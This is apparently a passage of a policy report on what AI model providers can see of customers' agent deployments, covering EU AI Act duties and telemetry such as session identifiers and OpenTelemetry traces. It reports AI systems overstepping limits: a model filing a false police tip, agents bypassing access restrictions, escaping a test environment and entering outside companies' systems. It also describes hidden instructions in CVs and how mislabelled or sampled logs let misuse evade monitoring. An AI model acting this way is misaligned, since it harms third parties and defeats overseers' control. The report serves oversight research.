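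The thieves could sign in to Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, without messaging Drift or sending its model a request. The company that trained the model would have had no tool call to inspect, so even perfect monitoring of its API would not have revealed the theft.

Other companies were better placed to notice the misuse. Salesloft controlled the platform where the tokens were stolen. Salesforce received the sign-ins, but they used valid tokens for connections that its customers had approved. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. Each customer could have looked for unusual downloads in its Salesforce records, if it remembered that the chat agent on its website had access to them.

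The customers also depended on what Salesloft told them. On August 20 the company cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce and asked customers to sign in again, which made the old tokens useless in Salesforce. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft did not say in its notice that anyone had stolen tokens. Google issued a public warning six days later. Until then, a customer could follow the instructions and restore the connection with no reason to check whether its data had been stolen.

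### Binance: an internal AI tool

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's preliminary report describes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the misuse of an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). A Binance engineer downloaded a malicious file disguised as a technical test for the job. The attackers then moved between developers' machines until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions.

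The AI tool was one step in this sequence. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

How much the model's provider could have detected depends on how Binance ran the tool. If it used an outside model through an ordinary API, the attackers' requests would have reached the provider under Binance's own key. The provider might have noticed an openly malicious request or a sudden change in the pattern of use, but an intruder using an engineer's account can ask how an internal system works in the same words the engineer would routinely use. The provider would not have received information about the job interview, the compromised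 laptops or the commands to the wallet service unless someone put it into a prompt. If Binance ran a downloaded model on its own machines, no outside provider would have received anything.

Binance controlled the laptops, the AI tool and the wallet service, so it was the only company that could connect the events or withdraw access. After the theft, it rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

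### A false police tip from Anthropic's own system

In these two thefts the provider could not see the whole system, but a provider that can may still be slow to catch a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic had full visibility when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

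Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups several cases, including the tip, into four kinds. Two of these are submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

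Anthropic had trained the model and was running the system that used it, so no customer's software or privacy agreement limited its view of the submitted form. But a person or an automated check still had to pick that form out from everything else the company's agents were doing. A provider that got full session records from every customer would have to do the same on a far larger scale, and would know less about which actions the customer intended.

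The police also had the form, but not necessarily any sign that an AI had sent it. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they are AI. Only seven of the agents had stable, published technical details that would let a website recognise their traffic.

Experience from a provider's own premises may also be a poor guide to other deployments. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal hosted the improved agent in its own building, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Records from Anthropic's offices alone would have given little warning that journalists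 could talk the agent into such decisions.

### What deployers know about their own agents

A deployer can check details that a provider has to guess, such as whether a database is live or whether a token allows changes, but it may not have done so. In the recruitment firm, the developer who created the database token may know its scope, while a manager decided to switch off approval for rejection emails and an IT department pays for the calendar, so each could answer part of a provider's questionnaire. If the developer leaves, the token may keep working when nobody at the firm knows what it allows.

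Twelve of the 30 agents in the Index offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can trace what an agent did in a particular run.

Stein cites a survey of people who build and run agents in which 68% said they restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a step limit does little to control access. An agent with a powerful token can delete a database in one step, and the limit may not cover an agent that everyone has forgotten.

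Even a company with unusual expertise can lose track of what its agents do. By August 2026, agents that Anthropic staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff built tools to show them what the agents were doing. A small firm could run as many agents per employee without anyone to build such tools.

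Neither the Index nor the study by Wilmers and colleagues tested whether a company could list all its agents, the credentials each one holds and what those credentials allow. After the Salesloft theft, customers without an up-to-date list had to work out during the investigation what their chat agent could reach. With one, they could have found Drift's access to Salesforce and Google Workspace on the day of the first notice and started checking both.

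## What model providers are required to assess

The EU AI Act places separate assessment duties on companies that train the most capable models and on companies that build high-risk systems. The builder of a recruitment agent, for example, has to know what the agent connects to in order to assess it. A model provider can meet most of its own duties without knowing what its customers connect, by testing the model with many tools and assuming that some customers will give it wide access. These tests show what the model can do, but not how many customers have given it wide access or what they have changed since.

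### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Because the assessment covers use, it includes customers' deployments, but the article does not list the facts a provider has to collect about them.

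The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on Article 55.

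The chapter covers only systemic risks, so it leaves out much of the harm an agent can do. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Providers must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Bias that leads one recruitment agent to reject a qualified forklift driver is not a systemic risk, though it might be if thousands of agents shared it. A provider that tests only the model would not find out how many such agents there are.

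The Code applies to models and not to the systems that other firms build on them, but assessments under the Code should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture and the other software into which a customer may integrate the model. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of business users. The assessment therefore covers integrations and autonomy settings, at least in general terms. The table shows how much a provider has to know about them.

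| Duty in the Code | Deployment facts it draws on | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (Measures 2.1 and 2.2) | Tools, human oversight, users | What is reasonably foreseeable |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Tools and software used with the model | Integrations planned for the model, or known from similar models |
| Risk modelling and estimation (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | Paths to harm, their probability and severity | An estimate, which may be a single word such as "moderate" |
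| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | Effects of the model after release | What appropriate methods reveal, including monitoring of the provider's own systems |
| Incident reporting (Measures 9.1 to 9.3) | Chain of events, harm, the model's part in it | The best of the provider's knowledge |
| Documentation (Measure 10.1) | How the model fits into AI systems | Whatever the provider is aware of |

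The provider must evaluate the model with tools and surrounding software that match what it expects customers to use. It can draw on integrations planned for the new model. It must also consider those in current use with similar models, but only "if such integrations are known to the Signatory" and it cannot rule out a similar use. A provider that knows its customers connect models to applicant databases should therefore test with something equivalent, even if it does not know that the recruitment firm exists.

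Risk modelling starts from a scenario, such as hidden instructions in a document causing agents to steal credentials and pass the instructions on. The provider then traces how this could lead to large-scale harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Both estimates depend on what real agents can reach. A provider without figures on that access can still give a rough rating, but it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also explain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, what it has assumed about how customers will use the model and build it into their systems. The AI Office can then challenge those assumptions, even if nobody has the figures.

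The Code lists eleven example methods for post-market monitoring, including collecting feedback from users, offering rewards for reported bugs, watching public forums and software repositories, and analysing logs and metadata in ways that protect privacy. Providers must take the examples into account but need not use all of them. However, if a provider offers or deploys a system built on its own model, it must monitor the model there. Anthropic therefore has to monitor Claude as part of Claude Code, but the Code doesn't require it to monitor each agent that a customer builds.

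Providers must also update their reports to the AI Office within a reasonable time of becoming aware that the model's use or integrations have changed materially. They must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An update could be needed if customers generally began letting agents make payments, but not if only the recruitment firm switched off approval for rejection emails.

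Providers must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within 10, and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights within 15. Each period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. According to the Code, the relevant information is often scattered, and some may be lost by the time the provider learns of the incident. The Code therefore requires providers to check police and media reports and to tell downstream companies how to report problems. The period may never begin if the deployer doesn't report the incident and the press doesn't identify the model.

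These limits on required knowledge could discourage providers from looking for integrations, since a provider that knows of fewer has fewer to test and document. The Code partly guards against this by requiring providers to gather information actively and to interpret its terms in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A provider that ignored published reports about its customers' agents would have trouble defending itself. But the Code does not set a minimum share of traffic to examine or number of customers to interview. The AI Office would probably find it harder to show that a provider should have discovered an integration than that it ignored one it knew about.

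US law requires providers to know even less about deployments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, describe the intended uses of each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is the use they can already see best. The act does not require them to find out which tools or accounts their customers have connected. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

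### Testing for the worst plausible deployment

A provider that can't see its customers' deployments can build a demanding test deployment. It gives the model a simulated office with email, a web browser, a database and a payment service, grants it full permissions, and lets it act without human approval. Testers then plant hidden instructions in documents, ask for harmful tasks, or leave the model to work for hours. If the model does no serious harm under these conditions, the provider has some reason to expect it to be safe in an ordinary deployment, where it has fewer tools and a person checks the results.

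Testing a model with generous access to tools and permissions works best for assessing deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack will choose the tools and permissions that suit the attack, so at least one attacker may well build the worst plausible configuration, even if no ordinary customer would. The provider needs to know what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and it can learn this from such a test.

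For accidents and attacks on ordinary customers, the provider also needs to know how common each configuration is. Suppose a provider tests a recruitment agent with write access and finds that hidden instructions in a CV succeed in altering another applicant's record in 2% of attempts. Let *N* be the number of CVs with such instructions that real agents process, *s* the share of them that reach agents with write access, and *q* the success rate. The expected number of altered records is:

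*N* × *s* × *q*

A batch of 1,000 malicious CVs would lead to 2 altered records if *s* is 10%, and 12 if it is 60%. The test measures only *q*. The provider could assume that every agent has write access and plan for 20 altered records, which is a safe upper limit if the test was realistic. But it couldn't tell from that number whether the problem was getting better or worse, or which customers to warn.

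A provider also can't test every combination of access. An agent with up to 20 tools could have more than a million different sets of them, or about 3.5 billion if each tool can be absent, read-only or writable. Testing the model with all 20 tools at once is a sensible shortcut, but it can miss some dangers. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to leak a file may email it. Without an email tool, it might instead request a web page and put the file's contents in the address. A test with every tool available might record only the email, and the provider might then wrongly conclude that removing the email tool would prevent the leak.

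The test also covers only the tools its designers thought of, and a customer may later connect a private system the provider has never heard of. The provider can rerun the test with new public tools as they appear, but it wouldn't know when the recruitment firm gave its agent write access.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. A sealed simulation would have prevented this but would have been less like the systems customers use. The Code requires evaluations whose results hold outside the test environment, and it suggests that providers document how that environment differs from real conditions.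 Providers that don't know their customers' conditions can document those differences only in part.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The recruitment firm has duties that depend much more directly on how it configures the agent, because it is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 9 of the Act requires it to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The firm has to identify the risks of using the agent for its intended purpose, estimate them for that use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. To do this, it needs to know whether the agent can change applicants' records and whether a recruiter checks the agent's rejections.

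Under Article 72, the firm must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the agent interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires the firm to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, and sooner for deaths and the most severe disruptions. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory screening could qualify.

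A firm that uses its own agent has this information in-house, though it may be spread across departments. If the firm sold the agent to 300 employers, it would be in a similar position to the model provider, because it might not know which database each employer had connected or whether they had switched off approval. The Act partly allows for this, since the monitoring data under Article 72 can come from deployers as well as other sources. The company that trained the model has none of these duties for the firm's agent, but it would have them for a recruitment agent it sold under its own name.

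Article 9 will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027. It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists both articles as applicable since August 2, 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. This reading is hard to apply because the regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

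The amendment also affects which authority learns of an incident. If one company or corporate group developed both the model and a high-risk system built on it, the system's provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. The recruitment firm built its agent on another company's model, so it would report to a national authority instead. Article 73 does not require the firm to tell the model's provider. If the same flaw in a model caused two agents to fail, the reports could therefore go to different regulators.

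### Who could compile an inventory

Nannini and colleagues argue that compliance starts with "an exhaustive inventory" of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They recommend this because they think an agent's actions, rather than its design, determine which laws apply. For example, data protection law applies to an agent that reads CVs, and a company without an inventory could easily miss this.

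This advice is for system providers. The recruitment firm could compile most of the inventory in an afternoon by checking its code, its list of credentials and its contracts. An "exhaustive" inventory is still hard to produce for an agent that searches the web, but the firm could list the search tool, the kinds of site the agent may visit and what the agent does with the results.

A model provider that sells access through an ordinary API could compile only parts of the same inventory. It could list the tool calls the model has output and any connected systems named in the tool descriptions. It would miss data flows that bypass the model, such as a nightly transfer from the applicant database to the payroll system. It could identify many of the affected people from their CVs, but not anyone the firm filtered out before the agent started work.

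A provider that hosts the agent could fill in more of the list. A provider with many customers could also compile an inventory of common types of integration. An entry such as "Recruitment agents often have access to calendars, email and applicant records" is enough to design a realistic test, but not to establish whether one firm's agent is lawful, which is the purpose of Nannini and colleagues' inventory.

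They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. An agent might drift, for example, as it accumulates memories of earlier cases. An inventory compiled at launch would not reveal this drift, so someone has to keep checking what the agent does. For the recruitment agent, only the firm both has the records and knows what the agent is supposed to do.

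### Article 53 and the direction of information

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that intend to build systems on it. The information must help them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties. This includes the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of system that can use it, and how it can interact with outside software. According to the European Commission, the Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation.

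The article doesn't require the system provider to send any information back to the model provider. The recruitment firm can expect the model provider to tell it that the model supports tool calls and where it is unreliable. The firm doesn't have to disclose that it has connected an applicant database, or report six months later that the agent can now write to that database. The model provider must also keep technical documentation on the model for the AI Office, but this duty doesn't entitle it to its customers' inventories of tools and accounts.

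Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They also doubt that provider disclosure duties can deal with responsibility spread across many companies. Their criticism applies well to Article 53. A model provider can accurately describe how its model responds to hidden instructions, and the recruitment firm can read the description carefully, without the provider learning that the firm has removed the human check that would have limited the damage. The Safety and Security chapter encourages cooperation and information-sharing agreements with downstream companies but leaves the terms to the companies.

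### Enforcement and guidance up to December 2026

Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and to use its formal powers only when those are not enough.

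The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under the chapter. A small team can question that many providers about their methods, but it could not check the providers' assumptions against more than a handful of their customers' deployments.

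*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concern an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

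*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. One possible reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The incidents arose in the companies' own tests, where no customer had chosen the tools or permissions, so they don't raise the question of what a provider should know about a customer's agent. The answers may still show how closely OpenAI and Anthropic monitor use in general.

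The AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", but says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it a systemic risk. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help evaluating agent safety. The European Union's July amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but this adds nothing to what model providers must assess. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans for high-risk systems, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

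## Logs, session identifiers and other telemetry

The recruitment firm's software holds the database credential, applies the approval rule and receives the database's reply. It could record all of this and send part of it to the model provider, but in practice such records mostly stay with the deployer. The provider usually receives an identifier, which can link several requests but does not show what the agent had permission to do.

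### Agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures for finding out where and how people use agents. An agent identifier shows the other party to an interaction that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. It could be a label on a request to a bank, and could come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools and permissions and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and can pause an action, such as an unusually large payment, until the user confirms it. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs so that someone can investigate later.

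Monitoring doesn't require logs. A filter can block a harmful message without storing the conversation, which matters to customers who want their data deleted. But monitoring without logs catches only problems that are recognisable at once. It could stop the recruitment agent from emailing the whole applicant database to a stranger, but it would miss a bias that shows only across many decisions. Chan and colleagues also use a hiring agent as an example of a slow harm, and suggest that its worst effects might show only in data from many companies.

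Chan and colleagues propose that both the company running an AI system and the services it connects to keep logs, because the company's logs are better for explaining the agent's behaviour and the service's logs are better for establishing what the tool did. They call the company the "deployer", but they include firms such as OpenAI that offer a model through an API, which the EU AI Act would call providers. They present the measures as options that need more research, and suggest collecting more data only where an agent poses more risk.

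### Session and user identifiers

*Claude Code Digest* (pricci1, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a session identifier to every model request from Claude Code in March 2026. The identifier travels in a header, a labelled line sent with the request but separate from its content. A company that routes its staff's requests through its own server can now group them by session without reading the text. The company that runs the model also receives the header, but Anthropic could already follow sessions in Claude Code, its own product. The recruitment firm wrote its own software, so its developer would have to add an identifier.

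NVIDIA's *Session IDs* describes a fuller scheme in Dynamo, the company's software for running models. Each chain of reasoning and tool use gets its own identifier. A helper agent's requests can also carry the identifier of the agent that started it, and a final request can mark the end of the session. If the firm used this scheme for its overnight screening, each of the sixty-one conversations would have its own identifier, and all of them could carry the same parent identifier. Whoever ran the model could then reconstruct the job, except for the morning database update, which involved no model. Dynamo records the identifiers only if its operator has switched on tracing.

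OpenAI's *Safety best practices* instead recommends that customers send a stable code for each person who uses their product. The customer makes the code by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string that is hard to turn back into the original. If one person misuses the product, OpenAI can trace the activity to that person's code, with less risk of disrupting the customer's other users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, customers can have warnings about a particular code sent to their own support or investigation staff.

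The codes are optional, and they don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. They also suit unattended agents poorly. The recruitment agent runs overnight with no user present, so the firm would have to decide whose code to send. If it sent the same recruiter's code with every request, OpenAI could connect the requests to a person but could not tell one job from another.

Anthropic has called for research across the industry on ways to link API requests into sessions while protecting privacy.

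### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Most of the more detailed records use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry so one monitoring program can read records from many other programs. The record of a job is called a trace, and each timed step in it is a span. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that an agent's run, a model call and a tool call each become a span.

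OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields for recording an agent's run, including the agent's name and version, the model, the amount of text processed and a conversation identifier. The identifier is expected only when the software has one readily available. Developers who manage the conversation history themselves, as the recruitment firm does, may add one but don't have to.

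Under the conventions, the system prompt, messages and tool definitions are not recorded by default. The conventions warn that prompts and messages may contain sensitive information, and advise against routinely recording tool definitions because these can be large. A trace that follows the conventions can therefore omit the list of tools the agent had.

The agent spans have no field for a credential's permission scope, a person's approval, or whether the system is live. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* makes a related criticism, that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. An auditor would need those details, although a developer can trace a fault without them.

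The conventions are also still changing. The project added tool definitions in version 1.38 and fields for MCP in version 1.39, according to Greptime (2026). In June 2026 it moved the conventions to their own repository, where they still had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

Software makers can add their own fields, and some of these come close to providing the information that model providers lack. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the records that Claude Code can produce. For each tool call, they show whether it was accepted or rejected, and whether a saved rule, a checking program or a person at a prompt made the decision. Others show when a user changes the approval mode, connects an MCP server or installs a plugin. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (2026), OpenAI's Codex likewise records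 a session identifier and tool decisions, along with a label for the environment.

These records go to the deployer. A Claude Code customer has to switch them on and choose the server that receives them. Anthropic separately collects operational telemetry for itself. A firm that writes its own agent has to produce its own records, though *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a framework that adds structured logging to an agent without changing its code.

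### Audit logs for business customers

Model providers also keep logs that their business customers can retrieve. With Anthropic's Compliance API, a customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can fetch transcripts of its staff's sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The transcripts include the content of tool calls. At launch, the API did not cover Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, or sessions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

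A customer with only a developer account, like the recruitment firm, can retrieve just an activity feed of administrative events, such as the creation of a new API key.

Similarly, OpenAI's compliance logs cover a company's ChatGPT workspace but not the applications its developers build on the API, according to the security vendor Enkrypt AI. In December 2025, OpenAI began exporting compliance data as files that cannot be altered, and added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, says the exports also cover requests to connected apps and the runs of a company's own ChatGPT agents.

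Audit logs are thus most detailed for products where the provider could already follow a whole session, and least detailed for agents that customers build on the API. Even a company that hosts agents may keep poor records of what they do. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a hosting platform that kept only the most recent log entries. It had no searchable history, no traces of an agent's path and no alerts for unexpected behaviour.

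### Gateways and connected services

A gateway is a program that a deployer places between its agents and the models or tools they use. A gateway in front of a model records the same requests that the provider receives. A gateway in front of the tools records the calls that the agent's software actually sent and the replies it got, so the deployer can tell whether a change went through or its software held or discarded it. The log belongs to the deployer, but a vendor that hosts the gateway will also have it.

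A gateway can also refuse a request. Anthropic offers business customers a similar feature on the provider's side, called inference hooks. Before the model processes a prompt, Anthropic sends it to the customer's security server, which can reject it. This is the kind of real-time monitoring Chan and colleagues proposed, except that the deployer does the checking.

The connected service has the best evidence of what happened. An applicant database, for example, can record which account signed in, what permissions it had and which record it changed. Its logs may not show that an agent was responsible, particularly if the agent shares an account with a recruiter. Each service also records only its own part of the job. The database would show that application 4127 became "rejected" at 2:14 a.m., and the mail server would show that an email went out a minute later, but neither would record the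 agent's reasons.

| Record | Who creates it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in a model request | The agent's software | The company that runs the model, and any gateway on the way |
| OpenTelemetry trace | The agent's software | The deployer |
| Audit log of a provider's product | The model provider | The model provider, and the deployer on request |
| Gateway log | The gateway | The deployer, and the vendor if it hosts the gateway |
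| Connected service's log | The service | The service, and usually the deployer |

If the deployer bought its agent from another company, that company may receive the traces and gateway logs instead.

### A sample trace

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example log entry for one tool call, which links the session, the agent's plan, the tool and the token that authorised the call. The table applies the same idea to the recruitment agent's rejection of application 4127. It compares the firm's live and test deployments, which send identical requests to the model provider.

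| Field | Live deployment | Test deployment | Applicant's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 7f3a | c91e | No |
| Tool | Set application status | Set application status | No |
| Inputs | 4127, "rejected" | 4127, "rejected" | Yes |
| Permission scope | Read and change records | Read records | No |
| Approval | Automatic, by rule | Automatic, by rule | No |
| Environment | Live | Test | No |
| Result sent to the model | "Status updated" | "Status updated" | No |
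| Outcome in the database | One record changed | No change requested | No |

On the ordinary API, the provider receives the tool, the inputs and the result sent to the model, which are the same in both columns. The session identifiers differ, but they are random, so the provider can't use them to tell which deployment is live. The permission scope, the environment and the outcome in the database do distinguish the two.

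The permission scope and the outcome are harder to get wrong than the environment, because software can copy them from the database so nobody has to type them. But they distinguish a test from live use here only because the firm tests with a read-only account. Many developers test with full write access to a copy of a database. Their traces would also show "read and change records" and "one record changed", and only the environment field would show that no applicant was affected.

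The approval field doesn't separate these deployments, but it would show when the firm switched off approval for rejection emails.

Only the inputs contain an applicant's data, because they include an application number, 4127, that the firm can match to a person. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a trace format that can store a hash of a tool's inputs, so that two records can be compared without revealing the inputs. An ordinary hash would not protect this applicant. If the firm has 10,000 applications and four possible statuses, there are only 40,000 combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in under a second and find the match. The firm could mix a secret key into the hash or leave the inputs out of the record.

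It could send the other seven fields without any applicant's data. It would also have to include an identifier for the tool call, so that the provider could match the record to the call its model produced. The records would need little storage. At 500 bytes each, a million would take up half a gigabyte. By comparison, Claude Code cuts off a logged request at 60 kilobytes by default, and a million requests of that length would take up 60 gigabytes.

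### Wrong and missing fields

A self-reported field is accurate only if the settings behind it are. Codex takes its environment label from a configuration file. If the recruitment firm's developer copied the test configuration to set up the live agent and forgot to edit that line, the telemetry would label the live agent as a test until someone noticed.

Honest mistakes like this make a label less useful, but not useless. Suppose 250 of 1,000 deployments are live, and 10% of the live ones are wrongly labelled "test". The "test" group would then contain 25 live deployments and 750 real tests, so about 3% of it would be live. Without labels, the provider would know only that each deployment had a 25% chance of being live.

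Someone stealing data has a strong reason to label a live deployment "test", so the few live deployments with that label would include the ones that most needed attention. A provider could use labels to study ordinary customers' risks, but it would be unwise to relax its checks for misuse because a deployment is labeled "test".

Accurate fields can also mislead. Claude Code's records show whether a person or a rule approved a tool call, but what that label means depends on how the software runs. In an interactive session, if a user allows file edits for the rest of the session, that choice is recorded as a person's approval and later edits are recorded as approved by a rule. When a program runs Claude Code without a person at the prompt, the later calls carry the same label as the original choice. An analyst who counted the labels would find more human approval in the second case, although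 nobody had approved the later calls individually. If a rule allowed the call, the record doesn't show which rule.

Definitions of a session also differ. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* assigns one identifier to a full task, so the firm's overnight screening would count as one session. NVIDIA assigns one to each chain of reasoning, so the same job would count as sixty-one sessions. A provider that received both kinds of identifier from different customers could not compare those customers by the number of risky actions per session.

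Other records are never collected or never arrive. A developer can switch off the session identifier in Claude Code's usage figures. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork warns that if a company restricts which websites the agent's machine can reach and forgets to allow its own telemetry server, the records are silently dropped. The company might then take the empty log to mean that nobody was using the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that some products offer little or no usage monitoring.

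### Several models and changing tools

Many agents use more than one model. The recruitment firm might use one company's model to read CVs and a cheaper one from another company to write emails. Each provider would receive only its own part of the trace, and both might find nothing worth investigating. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem and add that someone could split an agent across several companies to avoid detection.

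The deployer is best placed to combine the separate logs, but this takes work even when one company runs everything. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of five agents that each write a separate log. To follow one request, an engineer has to combine the logs of every agent it reached. The usual solution is to pass a shared trace identifier from agent to agent. Anthropic's software for building agents does this automatically when the deployer's application already uses OpenTelemetry, so the agent's run appears inside the application's trace.

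OpenTelemetry warns that the field naming the model's provider may be wrong. Many companies offer models through a copy of OpenAI's interface, and the recording software may then write "openai" for a model that OpenAI did not make. An investigator who relied on that field could send an incident report to the wrong company.

A list of tools recorded when a session starts won't include tools that appear during the task. Claude Code records each new connection to an MCP server, but by default it leaves out the server's name and replaces the names of tools on servers that the customer added with a general label. From the default records, the firm could therefore tell that its agent had gained a connection and used it, but not that the connection led to the applicant database. Claude Code also records new connections rather than the tools available through them. If the supplier of the firm's calendar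 added a tool for cancelling interviews to a server that was already connected, there might be no new entry until the agent used the tool.

### Volume and secrets

Fifty engineers who each run several Codex sessions a day produce a lot of telemetry, and *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends keeping a random 10% of it for routine monitoring. That is enough to find a common problem. If fifty sessions contained the same error, the sample would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, but it would have only a 10% chance of including a disastrous session that happened once.

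Sampling logs is especially likely to miss harms that are spread across sessions. If an agent reads a confidential record in one session and emails it out in another, a deployer that independently samples 10% of sessions has a 1% chance of keeping the logs of both. The deployer could keep the logs of all high-risk actions, such as payments and deletions, and sample the rest. But it would have to know in advance which actions are high-risk, and reading a record usually isn't considered one of them.

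A company can keep complete logs without anyone reading them, as Anthropic's delay in noticing the false police tip showed. A model provider that received traces from thousands of customers would have to rely on automated checks.

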